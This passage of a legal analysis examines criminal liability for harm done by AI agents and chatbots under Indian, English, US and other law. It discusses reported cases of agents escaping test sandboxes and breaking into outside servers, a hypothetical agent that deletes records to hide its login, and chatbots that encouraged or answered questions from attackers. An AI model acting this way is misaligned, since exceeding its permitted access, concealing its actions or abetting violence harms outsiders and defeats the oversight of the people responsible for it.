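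Liability under section 51 does not depend on what the abettor foresaw. Section 53 applies when the act abetted has a different *effect* from the one intended, and it requires the abettor to have known that the effect was likely. If A tells B to injure Z seriously, and Z dies, A is liable for murder only if A knew that the injury was likely to kill. The distinction between an act and its effect is awkward to apply to software. If an agent copies a database so fast that the server crashes, the crash is an effect of the copying, so section 53 applies. If the agent shuts the server down to hide what it has done, the shutdown is a different act, and the user may be liable under section 51 without having expected it.

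AI agents make one part of the test easier to apply because researchers can measure how often they stray, whereas nobody knows how many armed robbers in a hundred kill. In ordinary English, a consequence is probable if it is likely or reasonably expected, and a 3 in 100 chance is neither. In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%. Those tests did not measure crime, but if rates of criminal shortcuts varied as much, the same instruction could make a user liable with one model and not with another. The user might not know either model's rate, which is a good reason to dislike a rule that ignores what the user foresaw.

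Many American states developed a similar rule, under which an accomplice to one crime is guilty of any other that is its "natural and probable consequence". Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so an accomplice who was only careless about the second crime can be convicted of an offence that normally requires intention. The *Model Penal Code* rejected the rule and requires the accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. California abolished the rule for murder by a statute that took effect in 2019. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a federal accomplice must intend to help with the specific crime charged, but left open whether there might be an exception for natural and probable consequences.

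International tribunals have used an equivalent doctrine, extended joint criminal enterprise, to hold people responsible for crimes that fell outside a shared plan but were a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of it. Some scholars would apply it to developers, commanders and users whose AI system does something they had not planned. Coco is not persuaded, mainly because the unplanned act must itself be a crime and a machine cannot commit one. He adds that these people may never have shared a criminal plan, and that the less predictable a system is, the harder it is to call its conduct foreseeable.

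### Hallevy's second model

Hallevy used the American rule for the second of his three models, natural-probable-consequence liability. It covers programmers and users who did not intend what the AI system did but ought to have foreseen it. Prakruti N illustrates it with a pilot who switches on an aircraft's automatic pilot and later tries to change course to avoid a storm. The system treats this as a threat to the aircraft and ejects the pilot, killing him. Under this model, negligence is enough to make the programmer liable, because the programmer should have foreseen the danger and guarded against it.

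The model combines two different cases. A programmer or user who was only careless would be guilty of an offence that requires only negligence. One who set out to commit a crime through the AI system and also caused another would be liable for the second as if they had intended it.

Hallevy's *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* presents all three models as possible within the current definitions of criminal law. This is correct for the careless programmer but adds little, because India already has an offence of causing death by negligence, and a prosecutor in the ejected pilot's case could charge it without mentioning abetment. Hacking offences generally require intention or knowledge, so a prosecutor in the price-collection case would have no negligence offence to charge.

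The person who intended a different crime is the harder case, and here the model has the same faults as the rule it came from. It punishes people for an intentional crime because they failed to foresee it, an approach that *Jogee*, California and the *Model Penal Code* all reject. It also requires someone to have committed the second crime, and Hallevy thinks an AI system can be that offender. The preface to his book describes AI systems as possible "perpetrators, accomplices and mere instruments". Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, accordingly places him among the "expansionists" and calls him the AI "Believer". Anyone who thinks that only persons can commit crimes has to reject this part of the second model too, except under a law such as India's, which does not require the one who acts to be guilty.

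Prakruti N suggests grounding the model in vicarious liability, treating the programmer as the AI system's parent and the user as its master. This would make matters worse, because vicarious liability is mainly a way of deciding who pays compensation, and courts do not ordinarily imprison parents for a child's thefts. Hallevy's model at least requires the programmer or user to have been negligent.

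### A user who asks for one crime and gets another

Suppose the firm's owner gives the agent a password stolen from one of the competitor's employees and tells it to copy the customer list. The agent copies the list, then deletes a week of the competitor's records, including orders, to hide the login. The owner never thought about deletion.

| Law | Copying the list | Deleting the records |
|---|---|---|
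| India | Guilty | Probably not guilty, but section 51 gives the prosecution an arguable case |
| England | Guilty | Not guilty, because the owner did not realise that it might happen |
| United States (federal) | Guilty | Guilty of causing damage by intentional unauthorised access |

The owner intended the copying, so no court needs the law of accessories for that.

An Indian prosecutor would argue that the owner aided a break-in by supplying the password, and that a different act, the deletion, was then done with that aid. The prosecutor could distinguish the illustration of the burning house because destroying evidence is more closely connected with a break-in than theft is with arson. If a court accepted that a person can abet software, the owner would be guilty if the deletion was a probable consequence, and the model's test results would become important evidence. More likely, the court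 would read abetment as requiring a second person. It would then have to ask whether the owner personally had the fault required for the damage offence, and the owner did not have it.

In England the owner cannot be an accessory to the deletion, since no other person committed an offence. The owner would not be an accessory even if the agent were a human hacker, because after *Jogee* the owner would have to intend to assist or encourage the deletion. But the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer or its data, including by causing someone or something else to do it. An owner who realised that the agent might destroy records, and unjustifiably took that risk, would be guilty as a principal.

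Accomplice law does not apply to the American owner either, but that owner is worse off because of how the hacking offence is worded. The CFAA makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, cause damage and loss. It requires no fault for the damage. The Ninth Circuit's view is that a user accesses a computer with the help of a tool. On that view, the owner intentionally accessed the competitor's server, and the deletion resulted from that access.

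### A user who asked for no crime

In the original price-collection case, the owner asked only for prices, and nobody instigated an offence.

Section 46 of the BNS helps the prosecution against a dishonest user, but here it helps the owner. If the court puts a capable adult with the owner's intention and knowledge in the agent's place, that adult would believe the task is to read prices, would know nothing about a stranger's password, and so would not be acting dishonestly.

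Section 51 almost certainly does not make people liable as abettors for crimes that grew out of entirely lawful requests, although a prosecutor could argue that it does on a literal reading. The section applies when "an act" is abetted and a different act follows, and it does not expressly require the first act to be an offence. Collecting prices is an act, the owner instigated or aided it, and a break-in followed. But the section refers to "the abettor", a word that section 46 explains in terms of abetting an offence, and all three illustrations to section 51 begin with a serious crime. Foster's rule had the same limit, since he justified it by the wickedness of what the instigator had advised. Even on the literal reading, a shortcut that occurs in 3 of every 100 blocked tasks is not a probable consequence of asking for prices.

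The developer supplied the means, but under section 45 a person aids an act by doing something *in order to* facilitate it. The developer released the model to sell it, and the developer's rules forbade what the agent did. The prosecution might rely instead on the developer's failure to correct the behaviour. The BNS defines "illegal" broadly enough to include omissions that would support a civil claim, so careless inaction could qualify as an illegal omission. The omission would still have to be intentional aid, and failing to fix a known fault does not normally meet that requirement.

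Under English accessory law, both are clearly not guilty. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder had secretly taken £250 more for a house than regulations allowed. Magistrates convicted two solicitors who handled the sale, but the Divisional Court quashed the convictions because the solicitors did not know about the extra payment, which was the fact that made the sale criminal. The firm's owner is in the same position.

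The case against the developer is closer under the Serious Crime Act. On the figures used earlier, a developer with 1,000 customers like this firm would expect about 600 break-ins a year. Section 45 requires a belief that an offence *will* be committed. The developer does not believe that any particular customer's agent will break in on a given day, but it is practically certain that some will. The prosecution would have difficulty proving fault, because the software has none, and if the court uses the developer's state of mind instead, the developer knew such logins were unauthorised but did not intend to get into anyone's computer. The Act also has a defence for people who acted reasonably. The developer would probably be acquitted, though a company that knew the figure and did nothing about it would have a weaker claim to that defence.

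The prosecution has no comparable option under American law. An accomplice must intend to help the crime succeed, and neither the firm nor the developer intended that. Where the natural and probable consequences rule survives, it applies only if the accomplice meant to help with an initial crime.

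## When nobody intended a crime: recklessness and negligence

Neither the firm nor the developer in the price-collection case wanted a break-in, so a prosecutor would have to build a case on the risks they took. The developer knew that its model took this shortcut in 3 of every 100 blocked tasks, and released it anyway. The firm let an agent act on the internet and may not have watched what it did. Criminal law does punish some risk-taking, and most drivers who go to prison for killing someone never meant to hurt anybody. But whether taking a risk is enough for a conviction depends on the offence, and legislatures wrote the hacking offences so that it rarely is.

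### What the CFAA requires

The CFAA has separate fault elements for accessing a computer and for harming it. The table covers the offences most relevant here and follows the official text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Offence | Fault for the access | Fault for the damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intention | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in some cases, such as access for commercial advantage |
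| (a)(5)(A), sending harmful code | No access needed, but the offender must send the code knowingly | Intention | 1 year, 10 if a listed harm follows, up to life for a death |
| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intention | Recklessness | 1 year, or 5 if a listed harm follows |
| (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intention | None | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year and damage to ten or more computers.

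Of these offences, only (a)(5)(B) is based on recklessness, and only as to the damage. Someone who releases software without caring which computers it accesses has not committed this offence unless they also accessed a computer intentionally. The price-collection case would also fail on damage, because the statute defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a customer list neither alters the list nor makes it unavailable.

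Under the remaining provision, (a)(2), a prosecutor could call the access intentional because the firm's owner intended the agent to visit the competitor's site. But the owner did not know that the agent would log in with a stranger's password. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that under Justice Department rules, prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. The owner's position would be worse if the agent had reported that the site was blocking it and the owner had told it to keep trying.

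In an older *NYU Law Review* article, Kerr observed that most American laws on unauthorised access require knowledge both of the access and of the lack of authorisation. Defendants had disputed the fault element only where the offence also required damage, admitting the access but denying that they meant to cause harm. With AI agents, the dispute shifts to whether anyone intended the unauthorised access.

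### The Morris worm

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) is the best-known case of a program that did more than its author wanted. Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student at Cornell. In October 1988, to show how poor network security was, he began writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

Morris didn't want his worm to disrupt anything. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether each computer already had a copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. He worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. After he released it on 2 November, computers at universities, military sites and medical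 research centres crashed or froze, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with it. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of (a)(5). He argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the disruption as well as the access. The court disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 statute attached a fault element to both the access and the harm, and the 1986 version kept only the one for access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

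*AI Gone Rogue*, by three lawyers at an American firm (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), cites the case as guidance on AI agents, and some of it applies to them. It did not help Morris that he chose none of the individual computers, that the worm spread without further direction from him, or that his purpose was to expose weak security. A researcher who released an AI agent to enter strangers' computers and leave a harmless note would be in much the same position.

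The Morris case does not cover people who intended no break-in. Morris designed the worm to get into computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords, but misjudged how much disruption it would cause. In the price-collection case, nobody intended the break-in. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case that Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limit because the carmaker meant to send the software update that caused the damage.

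The *Morris* opinion also provides some of the best evidence against stretching the statute. It recounts that in 1986 Congress raised the fault element in (a)(2) from knowledge to intention. The Senate committee wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and had in mind a person who stumbles into somebody else's files. A developer whose software does this is in a slightly different position, but Anthropic's failure to check the internet connection can fairly be called careless.

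### Testing a model without its safeguards

Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor could use (a)(5)(B) against a company that directs a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it a way to reach the internet. They say this conduct could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

That is a plausible description of what OpenAI did in July. Voss (2026), a software developer, points out in the essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that the ExploitGym paper appeared on 11 May, listed OpenAI among its contributors, and reported agents using flaws other than the ones assigned to them. The paper also found that OpenAI's normal filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of attempts. So when OpenAI ran the test without the filters, it already had a measurement of what they prevented. The paper is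 weaker evidence that anyone expected an escape, because its agents had permission to attack their targets. The alerts of May to July bear on that much more directly.

Voss also gives the defence's argument that removing the brakes for a crash test does not make the crash a crime. Recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and a company has a good reason to find out what its model can do before somebody else does. But a crash test happens on a closed track, so the comparison helps the defence only if the staff had good grounds to trust the sandbox.

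Even if a jury decided that they did not, and that they had been reckless, the prosecution would still fail under (a)(5)(B). That provision requires intentional access, and starting a test is not intentionally accessing Hugging Face's computers. On a broad reading of the Amazon ruling, OpenAI was the user and accessed whatever its agents got into, but that would establish only the access, not the intention. Cohen and colleagues do not explain how a prosecutor would overcome this problem.

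One suggestion is to find the required intent in the software. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* remarks that every element of a CFAA violation seems to be in OpenAI's announcement, but Voss objects that this works only if the model counts as the one who intended the break-in. The objection is sound, because a court that won't treat software as a person has no basis for convicting anyone on the software's "intent".

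Wilful blindness is a more conventional route. Under this doctrine, someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, suggests that it could apply to a company that gives powerful agents vague goals and avoids asking how they achieve them. But in *Global-Tech* (2011), the US Supreme Court required the defendant to believe that the fact was highly probable, and distinguished this from recklessness. A 3% chance is not a high probability. The doctrine would better fit a firm that switched off its agent's logs in response to several complaints about break-ins. Even then, it would prove only knowledge, whereas the CFAA offences in question require intention.

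The prosecution's case is clearest against someone who learns of unauthorised access and lets it continue. An engineer who sees that an agent has got into another company's servers, and tells it to continue so that the test can finish, is intentionally accessing those servers from then on. The staff on call on 27 June advised that OpenAI's test need not stop, but no public evidence shows that they knew an agent was inside anyone else's computer.

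### What American officials have said

Federal policy has focused on people who hack deliberately. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. According to Cohen and colleagues, this includes using AI agents to unlawfully access data that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. As Alston & Bird note, the order does not change the offences. Whether an unintended break-in is illegal therefore still depends on the statute.

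*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press article, discusses what this meant for the companies. The FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September. A week earlier, its director, Kash Patel, had told a congressional hearing that the bureau should go after people who created such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". Patel was talking about how to use the FBI's resources, and his remark is not a rule of law. Taken literally, though, it would spare a developer that kept selling a model it knew regularly broke into computers. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, was less specific, saying that the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

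Former officials disagree about what the existing law allows. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime section for federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, told the AP that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", but would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies was trying to do this. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Raj and Bailey have the stronger argument on the CFAA.

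At a Senate hearing in late September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". The comparison conveys why people find the lack of charges hard to accept, but it adds a human being who knew what they were doing, and prosecutors have no such person to charge.

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported on 13 October that California's attorney general had opened an inquiry but that nobody had filed criminal charges. It also reported that two senators had proposed extending the CFAA. Three days later, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise argued that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

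### Hacking offences in other countries

Under England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, typing an instruction to an agent can be enough for the conduct element, and the section 1 offence is complete even if nobody gains access. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a user who tells an agent to "break into something interesting" cannot use the lack of a specific target as a defence. But the user must know at the time that the access they want is unauthorised. Anthropic's staff believed their target was fictional, so they would not be guilty under section 1.

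Recklessness can be enough for two offences under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 3 covers impairing a computer or its data. Section 3ZA covers serious damage to such things as human welfare or the economy, and can carry a life sentence. As under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, recklessness is enough only for the harm, and the defendant must still have known that what they did to a computer, or caused to be done to it, was unauthorised.

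Under Australia's federal code, which would apply to the Medicare breach, causation would be easy to prove but fault would be hard. A person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's staff would have trouble denying that theirs did. But the basic offence of accessing restricted data also requires that they intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. India's Information Technology Act requires the hacker to have acted dishonestly or fraudulently.

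German law gives a prosecutor the best chance. Its offence of spying on data requires intention, but this includes *dolus eventualis*, which means the accused foresaw the break-in as a real possibility and accepted it. Someone who foresaw it but seriously trusted that it would not happen was only negligent, and the offence does not cover negligence. The developer in the price-collection case would cite its rules against such conduct as proof that it did not accept the break-in. The prosecutor would answer that nobody who had measured the rate could seriously trust that it would never happen.

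### From a 3% risk to near-certainty

A firm whose agent meets one blocked site runs a 3% risk of a break-in. If the agent meets 100 blocked sites and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). A developer whose customers' agents meet 10,000 blocked sites should expect about 300 break-ins, and chance alone would rarely take the total below 265 or above 335.

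The rate is less certain than that. If the developer ran only 100 blocked tests and saw 3 break-ins, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, or between about 60 and 850 break-ins. Even at the lowest rate, some break-ins are practically certain.

The *Model Penal Code* treats a person as knowingly causing a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. The developer meets that test if the conduct is releasing the model and the result is that some computers somewhere are broken into. But a prosecutor has to charge a particular break-in, such as the one at the competitor, and the developer knew only that there was a small chance of that one.

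There is a good argument for ignoring the difference. A man who puts one poisoned sweet in a bowl of 33 and hands them all out cannot defend himself by saying that each guest had only a 3% chance of getting it, because he knew that someone would be poisoned, and it does not matter who.

But the same reasoning would make every large carmaker a killer, since a company that sells a million cars knows that some of them will kill people. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes knowing that an activity will harm somebody in the long run from knowing that a particular act will harm a particular person, and considers the first ordinarily much less blameworthy. American tort law draws a similar line. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, near-certain harm counts as intended only if the defendant knew that it would happen to a particular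 victim, or to someone in a small group of people in a limited area. The poisoner's guests are such a group, but the developer's potential victims are not, because they include everyone with a website.

The poisoner also has no good reason for handing round the sweets, whereas the carmaker has a good reason for selling cars and takes precautions. They differ mainly in whether the risk was justified, which is what a court asks about recklessness. Near-certainty across many uses proves that the developer was aware of a risk and makes that risk much harder to justify, but the better view is therefore that it isn't knowledge of any one crime.

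Some invented figures illustrate the last point. Suppose that a break-in costs its victim $20,000 on average, and that the developer could remove the behaviour by retraining the model for $1 million. A firm with one blocked task imposes an expected loss of $600 on others, which might be a reasonable risk to take. The developer, with 10,000 blocked tasks, imposes an expected loss of $6 million that it could have avoided by spending the $1 million. A court would consider more than money in deciding whether the risk was justified, but it should count the risk across all the tasks that the developer's decision affected.

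Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, goes further. He thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say that it did not know its product was capable of this. After a second, third or fourth incident, another would be "at a minimum knowing". His argument better supports awareness of a risk than knowledge of a crime. Companies that have read about Hugging Face know that agents can break out of a test, but not that their own agent will do so in a product with its safeguards on. To prove that a company was aware of that risk, a prosecutor would need the company's own test results.

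### Negligence and predictable unpredictability

Where negligence is enough, a developer that never noticed the risk can still be guilty. But negligence offences mostly concern death and injury, and negligence is not enough in the customer list example. As Voss puts it, "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone", and the English, Indian and German hacking offences can't be committed negligently either.

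Suppose the competitor is a pharmacy. The agent's login locks the pharmacy's staff out of the prescription records for a morning, and a patient dies without an urgent medicine. A prosecutor could charge a homicide offence that does not require anyone to have intended the access. Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, and causing it with gross negligence is negligent homicide. India punishes causing death by a rash or negligent act with up to five years in prison. Germany has the same maximum sentence and requires only ordinary negligence. The offence is harder to prove under English law, which requires gross negligence, a duty of care towards the victim, and a serious and obvious risk of death that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A software developer could well deny that it owed any duty to the patients of a pharmacy it had never heard of.

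The developer would also say that nobody could have foreseen this. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend reject that defence for self-driving cars and other robots that learn. They argue that people who release a self-teaching machine among other people can foresee that it may get out of control, so they cannot use its well-known unpredictability as an excuse. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker something similar about a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not intend whatever the tiger did, but knew that it could happen.

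Without a limit, this would make it negligent to release any learning system, because something unforeseen can always go wrong. German law limits it through the idea of permitted risk. Society accepts road deaths because people want to travel by car, and a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has committed no crime. Gless and her co-authors would treat useful robots the same way and punish operators only if they failed to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

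Much then depends on how precisely someone must have been able to foresee the harm. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, which deals with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, Bo proposes a workable test based on whether the programmer could understand and foresee the particular risk, and whether dealing with it was part of their job. A programmer who designed a poor algorithm for recognising pedestrians might be responsible for a resulting crash. If the crash instead happened because someone had labelled the training pictures wrongly, Bo thinks the programmer arguably could not have foreseen it.

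By that test, the developer in the pharmacy case would have some trouble defending itself. It had seen its model use strangers' passwords, and correcting such behaviour was part of its job. A death from the loss of medical records is a less direct result, and a jury might find it too remote. The firm has a stronger defence, because a small business can reasonably rely on the developer to test the product, unless the developer had passed on the test results or the agent had done something like this before.

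More incidents will make this sort of harm easier to foresee, a point the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* makes about civil negligence claims. Those claims have to rest on ordinary tort law, because the CFAA lets victims of a violation sue, but not for negligent software design.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin argue for using objective standards much more widely. Because AI programs have no intentions, they say, the law should hold the people who design, deploy and use them to a standard of reasonable care. They reason that rules about guilty minds protect human liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. This is convincing for defamation and copyright, their main examples, but less so for criminal law, because the person who goes to prison is a human being and the reasons for requiring a guilty mind apply in full.

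### The nearest human

Self-driving cars have already led to prosecutions for negligence. In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was testing in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber a year later. According to Bo, the US National Transportation Safety Board found in November 2019 that failings by both Vasquez and Uber had contributed to the crash. Voss adds that Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. A grand jury nevertheless charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

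In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest and received probation in 2023.

Bo sees the Uber case as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible rather than programmers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a user a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The worry is serious, but these two drivers are imperfect examples, because each had a clear duty to watch the road and the means to brake. Their cases were also much easier to prove than a case against an engineer would have been. A prosecutor could show what Vasquez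 was doing at the time of the crash. To convict an engineer, the prosecutor would have had to find the one who decided to disable the emergency braking and show what that engineer knew about the consequences.

When an agent hacks a system, its user usually escapes criminal liability because they did not intend the break-in and carelessness is not enough. When an agent's mistake injures someone, there is again a danger of blaming the wrong person. Suppose a hospital has a nurse approve everything its agent does, and the agent proposes 400 actions a day. At ten seconds each, the approvals take more than an hour on top of the nurse's other work. If the nurse approves a fatal change to a prescription, the log will show the nurse's name and the time of the click, but not who decided that one nurse could check 400 actions. A court should ask what the nurse could realistically have noticed, and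 a prosecutor should find out who designed the job.

### Developers that test and publish

Recklessness depends on awareness, and developers become aware of risks by testing. Suppose one developer tests its model, finds the 3% rate and publishes it, while a rival sells a model that behaves identically but never tests it. If a crime requires recklessness, only the first can be guilty. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to test less and write down less. Developers have the same incentive to disclose less. OpenAI and Anthropic published the accounts that critics now read as confessions. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, notes that the incidents disclosed by the two companies and AISI all came from evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not from ordinary commercial use.

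This objection is strong against any rule that treats a bad test result as proof of guilt, but weaker against recklessness as courts apply it, which also requires the risk to be unjustified. Testing counts in a developer's favour because it is how a responsible developer finds out what to fix. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and the people who approved each decision to reduce safeguards, since such a record can be an effective defence. The record can also be used to convict them if it shows that someone raised the danger and a manager overruled them without a good reason. That seems right, and a company can avoid this outcome by taking the warning seriously.

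Negligence deals better than recklessness with the rival that did not test its agents. A reasonable developer would have tested them, so the rival's ignorance would not protect it under a negligence offence. This is the best argument for negligence offences in this field, although it has to overcome the usual reluctance to imprison people for risks they did not realise they were taking.

Neither point excuses a test that harms outsiders. Safety research does not entitle a company to immunity when it accidentally attacks a stranger's computers, just as Morris was not entitled to immunity. But prosecutors have discretion, and they would be wise to use it in favour of a company that found the problem itself, told the victims promptly and changed its practice. Anthropic's prompt notices would then count in its favour, and OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal would count against it.

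The developer in the price-collection case tested its model, but a jury would be more interested in whether it then tried to fix the behaviour, whether it told its customers, and who decided that 3 in 100 was low enough to sell the model.

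## When an AI encourages or hires a person to commit a crime

In the price-collection case, the software itself did the forbidden act. In other cases, a person does it after a chatbot approves the plan or answers questions about it, or after an AI agent pays for help with part of it. A human has then committed an offence that somebody could have abetted, but the AI system that encouraged it is not a person.

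### R v Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle found a masked man with a loaded crossbow, who said he was there to kill the Queen. The man, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail, had been exchanging messages for three weeks with "Sarai", an AI companion he had created on the app Replika.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) goes through the exchanges by date. Chail joined Replika on 2 December and told the chatbot three days later that he was an assassin. It replied "I'm impressed", according to Vice's report of the messages the prosecutor read out in court. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot answered "That's very wise" (Fortune, 2023). On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

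In other replies, the chatbot discouraged him. When Chail said he would probably die, it answered that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, and five more on licence. Prosecutors charged nobody at the company behind Replika.

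Hilliard found that by Christmas Day Chail was psychotic and believed that the chatbot put him in touch with an angel. But Chail had thought of killing the Queen early in 2021, before he became ill, and had bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika. The judge's remarks contain no finding that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, although Krook writes that the judge found this. They do record that one psychiatrist thought Chail's state of mind made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement, and that another thought the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. The judge himself mentioned one clear effect of the chatbot's words: Chail gave up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live.

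### The same words from a person

If a friend had sent Chail those messages, the friend could be liable for even slight encouragement under English law. The Supreme Court said in *Jogee* that the prosecution need not prove that the encouragement made any difference to what happened, so it would be no defence that Chail already had the crossbow. The trial would be about what the friend knew and meant. The friend could be guilty as an accessory if they realised that Chail was serious and they wanted him to go ahead, but not if they took it all for a *Star Wars* game (Chail called himself "Darth Chailus"). The jury would also have to consider the messages telling Chail to live.

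Krook thinks a human in the chatbot's place would probably have been guilty. That is right only if the human had the necessary intention, which the words alone do not prove. The chatbot produced the words without any intention to encourage the user. A companion app that tends to agree with its users might equally have praised a harmless plan.

A prosecutor would then have to look at the company's staff. They may have known that an agreeable chatbot will occasionally agree with something terrible, but an accessory has to know the essential facts of the crime being encouraged. A moderator who had read the message of 17 December and ignored it would have known those facts, but would still have done nothing to encourage Chail. The common law sometimes treats inaction as encouragement when the accused had a right to control what the offender was doing. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), the owner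 of a speeding car was guilty whether he was driving it or sitting beside the driver and letting her speed. Krook points out that a developer, by contrast, is not present when someone uses its model.

### The Florida State University shooting

Sarai gave Chail approval but little practical help. In Florida, the allegation is nearly the reverse.

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, faces two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*. WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) draws on a year of his conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which the station obtained through a public records request. Many were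 about history, exercise, video games or loneliness, and ChatGPT sometimes suggested he see a counsellor or contact a crisis line.

In April 2025 Ikner asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and how many victims it usually took to get media coverage. ChatGPT told him that a shooting there with three or more victims would almost certainly receive national coverage. He then asked about shotguns and Glock pistols, including how the safety worked, and finally when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT gave detailed answers. Investigators say the gunman used a shotgun and a Glock.

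James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026. Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be guilty as a principal if someone commits or attempts it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Uthmeier alleged that the chatbot had advised the gunman on the type of gun, the ammunition, and whether the weapon would be useful at short range. He said that if a person had been at the other end, "we would be charging them with murder".

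OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and did not encourage or promote anything illegal. It also says it approached law enforcement with information on its own initiative. In the civil cases, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But the widow of one victim told reporters that "OpenAI knew this would happen", according to PBS.

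Uthmeier's comparison is doubtful even if we accept its premise. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime be committed. Without that intent, a gun-shop clerk who explained a safety catch and a receptionist who said when the student union was busy would not be guilty of any crime. One person who answered all of Ikner's questions in order would have had good reason for alarm, but could have been alarmed without intending that anyone be killed. Uthmeier's comparison also assumes a human mind where there was none, as does Ohm's comparison of AI agents with OpenAI employees.

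In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the contract killer had followed. The publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has not conceded this, and intent is the point in dispute here. Krook cites tests in which eight of ten chatbots helped supposed attackers in more than half of their responses. Such results make it hard for a developer to claim that it could not foresee this kind of misuse, but they do not prove that the developer intended it.

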